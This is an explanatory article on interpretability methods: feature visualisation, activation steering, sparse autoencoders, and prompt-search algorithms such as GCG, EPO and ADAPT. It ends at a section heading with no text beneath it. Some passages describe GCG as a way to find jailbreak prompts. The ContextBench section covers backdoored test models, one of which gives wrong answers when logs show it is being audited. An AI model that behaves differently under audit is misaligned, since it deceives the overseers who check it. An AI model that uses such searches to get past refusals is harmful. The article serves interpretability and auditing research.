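# Feature visualisation, activation steering and sparse autoencoders: three ways to reveal what a neural network represents

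## What the three methods look for inside a network

Feature visualisation, activation steering and sparse autoencoders are methods for finding out what a trained neural network represents. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the computations inside a network. Feature visualisation produces an image or text that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Activation steering changes the network's internal numbers while it runs to see how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much shallower network that breaks those internal numbers into a long list of candidate features. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as a curved edge in a photograph or the mention of a famous person in a sentence.

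### Activations, units and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the new list to the next layer. The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but training sets the weights, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers in between represent. The list a layer produces for a given input is called the layer's activation, and each entry in the list is a unit.

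An image classifier is a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "cat" or "airplane". Its input is a grid of pixel values. Many classifiers use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. The responses of one filter across all positions form a channel. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), the literature uses "unit" both for a whole channel and for a single neuron in a fully connected layer, where each neuron receives input from the entire previous layer.

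Language models are mostly transformers, and their layout differs. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer has two kinds of component: attention, which carries information from one token's position to another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both read the stream and add their result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

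stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. Activation steering depends on this, because a vector that a researcher adds enters the computation in the same way as the model's own contributions.

The activation also depends on the position in the text. In the usual design, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" cannot reflect which meaning is intended, because the words that distinguish the two come later. So a statement about what a model represents needs to specify a layer and a position.

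### Why researchers study directions

The obvious way to read an activation is one unit at a time, and sometimes this works. Researchers have found units in image classifiers that respond to curves, to dog heads or to cars. Many other units respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that units with one clear meaning seem to be the exception in large language models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points out a parallel in neuroscience, where the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a human brain cell known for responding to pictures of the actress, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

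Nothing in the architecture makes the residual stream's units special, which is a further reason not to expect each one to represent a single feature. If an engineer rotated the whole stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to undo the rotation, the network would compute the same outputs, but every unit would hold a different mixture of features. MLP neurons and convolutional channels are different because ReLU acts on each of them separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual units. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of units a privileged basis.

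The alternative is to look at directions. An activation with d units is a point in a space of d dimensions, and moving in one direction in that space changes many units at once, in fixed proportions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a feature as a direction, and the distance of the activation along that direction gives the feature's strength. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. The hypothesis requires only this sum to be linear, so the computation that leads from pixels to "dog head" can be arbitrarily complicated.

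The best-known early evidence came from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". This pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one. The survey also describes an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the board from the model's activations with a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to predict a property. Accuracy was between 62% and 75% when the probe classified pieces as black or white, but reached 99% when it classified them as "my" pieces or "your" pieces. The model had a linear representation of the board, but of a different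 property from the one the researchers first looked for.

What a result shows about the hypothesis depends on which version is being tested. The strong version is that all features are directions, but there are counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version is that some features are directions. This is hard to doubt but also hard to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis becomes testable only when a researcher names the model, the layer, the feature and the data. That seems right, and it means that success with one direction does not show that the method will work for another.

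### Superposition

A layer with d units has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, but the world contains far more properties worth representing. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra properties by letting directions overlap. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, a readout along an overlapping direction also changes slightly. The interference is tolerable if features are sparse, with only a few present in any one input.

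Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list, with a ReLU at the end. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A network without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however often the features were absent.

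The overlap can be small in high-dimensional spaces. Among n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))), a classical result called the Welch bound. This minimum is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, but only about 0.03 for 16,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. It would produce polysemantic units, but these have other possible causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features start with one unit each and the pair of directions is then rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere with each other. Polysemantic units can also appear in training even when there are enough units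 for each feature to have its own. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model.

### A layer with two units and three concepts

A small example makes the geometry concrete. A layer has two units and has to represent three concepts, along these directions:

f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.866), f3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

The three directions each have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, as far from one another as three directions in a plane can be. The activation h is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. An input that contains only concept 1, at strength 2, gives h = (2, 0).

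We read a concept back by taking the dot product of h with the concept's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For f1 this gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. For f2 it gives 2 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −1, and for f3 it also gives −1. The table includes some other inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | h · f1 | h · f2 | h · f3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 at strength 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
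| Concept 2 at strength 2 | −1 | 1.73 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Concept 3 at strength 2 | −1 | −1.73 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Concepts 1 and 2, both at strength 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| All three at strength 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit represents a single concept. Unit 1 goes up with concept 1 and down with concepts 2 and 3, so a reading of −1 could mean either concept 2 or concept 3. Unit 2 goes up with concept 2 and down with concept 3. The dot products distinguish the concepts better than the individual units do. When only one concept is present, the dot product with its direction gives the correct strength, and a ReLU removes the two values of −1 caused by interference.

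With two concepts present, the readout still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. With all three at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this loss with red, green and blue as the three concepts, where a dark red and a medium salmon map to the same point. The scheme works only if the three concepts rarely all occur together.

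### What each method is for

In feature visualisation, a researcher starts with a direction, say f1, and searches for an input whose activation has a very large dot product with f1. The input's appearance or wording suggests which concept f1 represents.

Activation steering also starts from a direction, but the researcher moves the activation along it and observes how the output changes. Adding 2 × f2 to h = (2, 0) gives (1, 1.73). This is the activation in the fourth row of the table, so the later layers respond as if the input had also contained concept 2. Steering along one direction also changes the readings for concepts whose directions overlap with it. Here, the reading for concept 1 falls from 2 to 1.

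Both procedures need a direction to work with. The example gives the directions, but nobody has a list of them for a trained network. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions. It is trained on a large collection of activations, such as (2, 0) and (−1, 1.73), without being given f1, f2 or f3, and it learns a set of directions from which each activation can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. These directions are unlabelled, so researchers still have to work out what each one means.

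### Top-activating examples

The simplest way to label a unit or a direction is to run a dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate that unit or direction most strongly. If the top ten images all show dogs, the label is "dog". These top-activating examples are real data and take little compute to find. They can be found without any of the three methods, and they are the baseline that more elaborate techniques have to improve on.

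The main weakness of top-activating images is that they cannot separate properties that occur together. If every photograph of a dog in the dataset was taken on grass, the top ten images show both dogs and grass, whether the direction stands for dogs or for grass. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) shows a case of this in an image model. An automatic labeller that saw the top-activating images described a feature as a bird perched on a branch. When the researchers fed the model a blank white image and added the feature's direction to its activations, the resulting description was of thin, tangled branches with berries. The first description included a bird because the photographs did.

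The choice of dataset can mislead in a second way. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the last layer of BERT, a Google language model, with sentences from four collections. For unit 221, the sentences that produced the strongest activation in three of the collections would each have supported a confident but different label. Those from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia reported events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

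The researchers then asked two annotators to look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 20 of 25 sets for units (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). The samples are small, but units did no better than random directions. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another. A shared pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction for anything.

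### Correlational and causal evidence

Top-activating examples show that a response and a property occur together in some body of data. This evidence is correlational, as is the evidence from linear probes. Causal evidence comes from changing something and observing the effect. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between the formation of a representation, where a property becomes readable from the activation, and its use, where later computation depends on the representation.

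Even in the small example, the network can represent a concept without using it. Suppose that the next layer takes input only from unit 2. Concept 1 affects only unit 1, so a researcher can read it from the activation along f1, and inputs with concept 1 will top the ranking for that direction. But changing the activation along f1 will not alter the output.

Feature visualisation tests which inputs cause a direction to activate. The researcher changes the input and observes what increases the activation, which can in principle show whether the direction responds to dogs or to the grass that appears with them. It doesn't show how the direction affects later processing. Steering tests how changing the activation along a direction affects the network's output, but not which inputs normally activate that direction. Training a sparse autoencoder involves no intervention. It finds regularities in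 recorded activations, and a separate test is needed to establish whether the network uses the resulting directions.

A successful intervention may not reveal every way a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that can steer models towards or away from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and forms that the experiment didn't test.

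## Feature visualisation: building an image or a text that excites a feature

Top-activating examples can only come from the dataset a researcher happens to search. In feature visualisation, the researcher instead adjusts the input itself until the chosen unit or direction responds as strongly as possible. As a formula, the goal is

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)]

where x is the input, a(x) is the activation of the target when the network processes x, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as x becomes less like a real image or text. "Argmax" means the x that makes the expression in brackets largest. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

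Almost any number that the network computes can serve as the target. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists a neuron at one position in the image, a channel across all positions, a whole layer and the score of an output class. If the target is a direction v, a(x) is the dot product of v with the layer's activation.

### The image algorithm

For images, the search has five steps.

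1. Fill an image with random values.
2. Run the network on it and record the target's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the objective would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds all of these numbers in one backward pass.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises or after a fixed number of rounds. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000.

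A unit that reads only two pixels, with weights 3 and −1, is a simple example. The gradient is (3, −1) for every image, so each step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, and the activation grows without limit unless the overall size of the image is capped. Among images of length 1, (0.95, −0.32) excites the unit most, and it has the same proportions as the weights. For a first-layer unit, the result is therefore a scaled copy of the unit's own filter. In deeper layers the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search climbs to a nearby peak that may not be the highest one.

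Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) under the name "activation maximization". They used a cap instead of a penalty, rescaling the image after each step to the average size of the training images. Their networks were small by today's standards, with three hidden layers, and had learned from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or from 12-by-12 patches of natural photographs. For each unit they started from nine random images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer unit's response is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks.

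### Why the unconstrained result is noise

Without a penalty, the same algorithm produces unrecognisable images when applied to a large image classifier. Olah and colleagues got images full of high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next, and the network responded strongly to them.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the gradient has an average size of 0.01 per value. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation then raises it by about 15, as long as the network behaves roughly linearly over so small a change. A person would see faint speckle at most. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer, exploit the same sensitivity.

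The network's design also contributes to the noise. Many classifiers shrink the image between layers by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. Olah and colleagues found that these operations create high-frequency patterns in the gradient, but did not think this fully explained the noise. They also noticed that a long enough search usually reveals some of what the unit detects, although noise still dominates the image.

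### Penalties, transformations and priors

Most of the progress since 2009 has come from better ways to restrict the search to plausible images. Researchers call these methods regularisers, though some do not use a penalty R(x).

The most direct approach is to penalise high frequencies. A common choice is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1, with the same amount of light and dark, has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore favours smooth areas, but it also discourages real edges and fine textures such as fur, because these too consist of differences between neighbours.

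A Fourier parametrisation describes an image as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the search adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues also rescaled the waves to match the statistics of natural images, in which broad waves carry most of the energy. Without this rescaling, plain gradient ascent on the waves would take the same steps as gradient ascent on pixels. The resulting images looked better and took shape sooner. The new coordinates reduced the noise when every other regulariser was switched off, but the search was still improving when it stopped, so it was hard to tell whether they lead to different images or only speed up the search.

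Random transformations are another way to reduce the noise. Before each run of the network, the algorithm shifts, rescales and rotates the image slightly, so the image has to excite the target under all of these changes. A shift of a few pixels breaks a noise pattern, which depends on the exact alignment of pixels with the network's filters, but a dog's ear still excites the target after the shift. The changes can be small. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by at most 5%, rotated it by at most 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

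Learned priors are the strongest constraint. The researcher trains a generative model on real images, then searches only among the images it can produce. The results look close to photographs, but it is unclear which details come from the network under study and which come from the generator. The same problem affects methods that edit an activation and decode it into an image with a generative model.

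Without regularisation, the search returns adversarial noise, while a very strong prior makes it return something close to a training image, with the same weaknesses as a dataset search. No setting between them is neutral, so the picture always reflects both the unit and the researcher's decision about what counts as natural.

Even a clean image shows only one input that strongly excites a feature. To find others, researchers can optimise several images at once and add a diversity term that penalises them for resembling one another. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit whose single best image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had a fur texture. Real images supported the reading that the unit detected fur texture, including one of a spoon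 with the colour and texture of dog fur. The diversity term can also add unrelated details just to make the images differ. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar objective to find changes to an image that don't affect a unit's response. It searches for a batch of images that all excite the unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible.

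### Vision transformers

Researchers developed these techniques on convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens, and early attempts to visualise its units gave poor results. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that success depends on where in the network the target unit is. They summed a unit's activation over all patches, penalised total variation, and applied random shifts, colour changes and noise. This method produced recognisable textures and objects for the hidden units of the feed-forward layer (MLP), but high-frequency patterns that people could not interpret for the keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention uses to decide what information to move between patches.

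Their explanation is that ViT-B/16, the model they studied most, has 3,072 units in each feed-forward layer but only 768 elsewhere, so it has to pack more features into each unit outside the feed-forward layers. That fits the superposition hypothesis. But the hidden feed-forward units also form a privileged basis, unlike the keys, queries and values, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, a picture may be unreadable because the researcher chose a poor target, even though the layer holds something readable.

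Ghiasi and colleagues paired each visualisation with real images and a map of the patches where the unit was active. One visualisation resembled gravel. The real image that excited that unit most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map showed that the unit was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard. Someone who saw only the real image could easily have labelled the unit "lizard".

Feature visualisations vary with the type of network. Zhu and Cangelosi ran the same Fourier-based procedure on three convolutional networks and a transformer, ViT-B/16. The images for the class "ladybug" showed red and black spots in all four networks, but the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines.

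### VITAL: matching realistic activations

Strong activation may be the wrong goal. An image tiled with twenty dog faces can excite a "dog" unit more than any photograph of one dog, and such repeated motifs are common in feature visualisations. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead looks for an image whose activations in the earlier layers are distributed like those of real images.

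VITAL uses about 50 reference images. For an output class, these are random training images of that class, and for a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that excite it most. The method records how each channel's activations are distributed across positions in the reference images, then adjusts the generated image to match, pairing values by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the generated image, and the sorted reference values are 0, 2 and 4. The largest activation is paired with the largest reference value, and so on, so the targets are 4, 0 and 2. The loss is the average squared difference, here 1, and the algorithm uses its gradient to change the pixels. A generated image with twenty dog faces would have far more high activations in a channel than any reference image, so the loss discourages this repetition.

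This shares a problem with dataset search. If most of the reference images for a bird's beak also contain grass, matching their activations will put grass in the generated image. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target's response.

To test whether the images were recognisable, they used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to identify each image's class. The table shows how often CLIP's top choice was correct. ResNet50 is a convolutional network and the other two are vision transformers. "Fourier" is the approach of Olah and colleagues, and MACO is a later variant that fixes the strengths of the waves at values typical of natural images and adjusts only their positions.

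| Network | Real images | VITAL | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8% | 68.2% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 10.3% |

In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images as a better fit to the class name, and their descriptions of the images were closer to the true class.

The gap is large, but the comparison somewhat favours VITAL. Its loss pulls each class image towards real photographs of that class, while the other two methods use no photographs of the class. Units inside the network are a harder test. For these, Görgün and colleagues measured how well a unit's activation separates the generated images from the 50 real images that excite it most, on a scale where 0.5 means that the two sets excite the unit about equally. VITAL scored 0.56, Fourier 0.31 and MACO 0.26, so the Fourier and MACO images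 excited the units less than the real images did, even though both methods maximise activation. Participants had trouble with VITAL's images of complex scenes, such as those for "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner", and on ViT-L-32 some classes, including "scorpion", did not appear in the image at all.

### Why text is harder

Step 4 of the image algorithm has no direct equivalent for text. An image can change by a tiny amount in any direction, but there is no token between "dog" and "dogs". Trying every text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^56 texts of 12 tokens.

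A language model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, before the first layer, and a feature's activation has a gradient with respect to that vector. Early attempts on BERT to optimise the embeddings freely and then replace each one with the nearest real token failed. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) note in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that the activation can fall sharply when the embeddings are replaced, because the nearest token may lie far from the vector that the search found.

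Later methods use the gradient only to suggest swaps. If a token with embedding e gives way to one with embedding e′, the activation changes by approximately

(e′ − e) · g

where g is the gradient at that position. One backward pass yields g for every position, and with it an estimate for every possible swap. The estimate assumes that the network responds in a straight line all the way from e to e′. A swap is a large jump, so the assumption often fails, and the algorithm has to run the model on the most promising candidates to see what they really do.

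Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), built in 2023 to find text that makes chat models comply with harmful requests, works this way. It starts from a random prompt, takes the swaps with the best estimates, tests a random sample of them and keeps the best. The prompts it finds rarely make sense, and are the textual counterpart of high-frequency noise in images. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, by Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), describes them as mostly random or glitch tokens, which limits their value for understanding what a network looks for.

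### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

a(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of the tokens in t)

where t is the prompt. The cross-entropy of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding tokens, so predictable text scores low. The weight λ sets the price of unnatural text. The best value differs from feature to feature and nobody knows it in advance, so EPO uses several at once.

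In the main experiments, the algorithm keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round it computes the gradient for every prompt, picks the 512 most promising tokens at each position and creates 32 variants of each prompt by swapping a single token. It runs the model on all 256 variants and keeps the best one for each λ. Such searches easily get stuck at a prompt that no single swap can improve, so every 30 rounds the algorithm discards all prompts but one and rebuilds the set. The result after 300 rounds is a range of prompts, from natural text with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation.

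The next table shows part of that range for one MLP unit in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an open language model. Ordinary text of this length has an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as normal.

| Activation | Cross-entropy | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 3.4 | STV is the best format on TV, the radio and |
| 2.10 | 3.9 | OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and |
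| 3.03 | 4.5 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or |
| 3.54 | 8.2 | UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA |

The third prompt reaches 86% of the activation of the fourth and is far easier to interpret. The first two rows show that small changes in wording can determine whether the unit is barely active or clearly active.

A single run of EPO can miss prompts that excite a unit much more strongly. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on one unit in layer 10, each time from a different random prompt, and the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Erhan and colleagues found that most starts lead to the same answer, but that was not the case here.

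### What ContextBench measures

EPO's first tests covered a few units and some random directions. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built around SAE latents, the dictionary entries that a sparse autoencoder learns from recorded activations. It originally had 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and now has 205, including latents from Llama 3.1 8B.

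The researchers chose latents that vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or to whole passages. They range from a latent for the semicolon to one for German text. Each property has three levels, and the set includes at least two latents for each of the 27 combinations. The task is to write a text that activates the latent as strongly as possible and still reads naturally. A text counts only if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9, since very low values usually mean that it repeats the same word. Separately, five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and their average ratings correlated closely with cross-entropy (a rank correlation of 0.94).

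Graham and colleagues also extended EPO to allow larger changes to the prompt. One variant, EPO-Assist, regularly shows the current prompts to GPT-4o and asks for natural-sounding versions. The other, EPO-Inpainting, freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second language model rewrite the rest. On the 102 Gemma latents, EPO's texts within the fluency range reached on average 3.1 times the highest activation in the dataset examples, compared with 3.6 times for EPO-Assist and 3.8 times for EPO-Inpainting. GPT-4o on its own, given the latent's description and its top-activating examples, reached 0.45 times.

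The benchmark also includes models with a hidden trigger. The researchers targeted the model's output, searching for a prefix that would make it behave as if the trigger were present. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never recovered a longer one. With two or three tokens, a search that swaps one token at a time gets no signal until the whole password is in place. Another model gave wrong answers when a system log contained signs that the model was being audited. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect such logs and used the probe's direction as the target. EPO's texts then produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, but the result suggests that a good target direction can matter more than a better search.

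### ADAPT

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, investigated why the search so often gets stuck. They first checked how well GCG's gradient estimates predict the effect of a swap. Swaps that raised the activation were hardly more likely to have high estimates than low ones. The largest gains, however, clustered among the swaps with the highest estimates, so the gradient is noisy but occasionally very informative. When they ran GCG repeatedly from identical prompts, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the dataset maximum. Starts written by the model beat random ones in 62% of comparisons.

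ADAPT's design follows from these results. It starts with a beam search, which builds prompts from single tokens by adding likely next tokens and keeps the most activating prompts at each stage. The search also inserts tokens in the middle of prompts, because ADAPT measures the latent's activation at the last token. If a latent detects one particular word, a search that could only append tokens would repeat that word and never improve the text before it.

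The search then runs 25 rounds of token swaps. On average, half of the candidate swaps come from gradient estimates, as in GCG, and the rest come from the model's own predictions of which tokens fit at that position. The prompts are divided into three groups, and each group always keeps its own best prompts, so near-copies of one early success cannot fill the whole set. A fluency penalty takes effect gradually so that it doesn't restrict the early search.

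For the main comparison, Cardoso and colleagues drew 486 latents from SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, 81 in each of six layers from layer 3 to layer 25. They sampled across the same three properties as ContextBench. They compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST, which uses beam search alone, and scored each prompt by the latent's raw activation, whether or not the prompt made sense. For each pair of methods, the table names the one that reached the higher activation more often and gives the share of latents on which it did.

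| More successful method | Compared with | Share of latents won |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods tended to fail on different latents, which is a good reason to combine them.

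ContextBench found the opposite for the older methods, as EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents. The scoring explains part of the difference, because most of GCG's texts fell outside ContextBench's fluency range. But even when all texts counted, the average output reached 3.3 times the dataset maximum for EPO and 2.2 times for GCG. The number of attempts probably matters too, since ContextBench ran GCG on one prompt at a time, while Cardoso and colleagues ran it on six independent prompts and reported the best. A ranking of these methods therefore holds only for a particular number of attempts and definition of success.

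A prompt that strongly activates a latent is only useful if people can understand it. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Fifty of the latents came from a sample weighted towards difficult cases. For each latent, the raters saw one prompt from ADAPT, one from GCG and one from GCG with a fluency penalty, in random order. They rated ADAPT's prompts significantly higher. For GCG's prompts, ratings correlated with activation (0.645), and prompts whose activation exceeded the dataset maximum were nearly always understandable. The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, and in a separate test it lowered activations.

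That last result goes against the reasoning behind EPO, but it is plausible for this purpose. If a latent responds to magnets, a jumble of words about magnets identifies it as well as a sentence would. But the raters had already read the paper's explanation of each latent and seen its top-activating examples, so their ratings measure how easily someone can recognise a known pattern in a prompt, which is easier than working out an unknown one. Fluency also has a different use in safety testing, which aims to find texts that a deployed model might receive. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) addresses a related problem by adapting gradient ascent to search for prompts that control traits such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user.

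### What a dataset search misses, and what the search costs

The layer-10 unit that Thompson and colleagues studied in 60 runs responds to phrases that introduce examples, which a dataset search would show. EPO also found that the misspelling "exmaple" activates it, which a search would reveal only if the dataset were large enough to contain the typo in a suitable context. EPO found combinations such as "i.e. for example", which people rarely write but which excite the unit more than either phrase alone. This suggests that the unit adds up evidence from several separate phrase detectors. At a normal level of fluency, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text.

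Synthesised text can also correct a label. For one latent in ContextBench, the dataset examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger responses with text about famous people from the past, so the label was too narrow. Another latent had a misleading description in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. GPT-4o used that description and wrote texts on the wrong subject. Graham and colleagues found that the latent responds mostly to the number "1".

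A search can also target two latents at once. Cardoso and colleagues looked for a prompt that would activate both a latent for Marvel films and a latent for magnets. The prompt they found contained "Stark magnet", after Tony Stark, a character in the films. This doesn't work for every pair, because two latents that each respond to a different specific token cannot both be highly active at the same position.

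A synthesised input shows only what a unit responds to most strongly. Below an activation of 5, the "example" unit responds to many prompts that have nothing to do with examples, and you can't tell this from the strongest prompts. Dataset examples can cover the whole range, and they are not always weaker. Thompson and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 random directions in each of seven layers of the residual stream. EPO found much higher activations overall, but a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO's fluent prompts.

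A dataset scan takes a lot of compute, but a single pass can record examples for thousands of latents, while feature visualisation has to start again for each target. One EPO run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor, and one run in the ADAPT comparison took about 80 seconds. In ContextBench, an EPO step took about one second, so 150 steps from each of three starts took roughly eight minutes per latent. VITAL needs about 40 seconds for a class image and two to three minutes for a unit inside the network. At 80 seconds each, the 16,384 latents of a single Gemma SAE would take 15 days on one processor. Feature visualisation takes less compute than a dataset scan for a handful of latents, or for a direction that no catalogue covers.

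## Tests of whether feature visualisations explain the network

A feature visualisation can strongly activate a unit and look clear to a person, yet still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Most experiments that test this show people the visualisations and ask them to predict the unit's responses.

### Choosing the more activating photograph

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants two photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. One strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional classifier from 2014, and the other was among those that activated it least. Participants had to pick the one that strongly activated the channel.

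Nine reference images that activate the channel most and nine that activate it least appeared at the sides of the screen. These were feature visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues in some trials, and further ImageNet photographs in others. A third group of trials had no reference images. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

In the first experiment, ten people judged 45 channels. They were right in 92% of trials with photographs as references, 82% with visualisations, and close to 50% with neither. With photographs they were also more confident and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, 23 people judged 80 channels and were right in 91% of trials with photographs and 72% with visualisations. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference, and picking channels known for their clear visualisations did not help much.

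The visualisations do contain useful information, but less than the top-activating photographs from a dataset search. The comparison might seem to favour photographs, since participants had to judge photographs, but Borowski and colleagues fairly answer that people mostly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. The task also hardly rewards participants for distinguishing what a channel responds to from what merely appears alongside it. Helping people make this distinction is the main advantage claimed for feature visualisation. If the reference photographs for a grass channel all show dogs on grass, for example, a participant who looks for dogs will often choose correctly.

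### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

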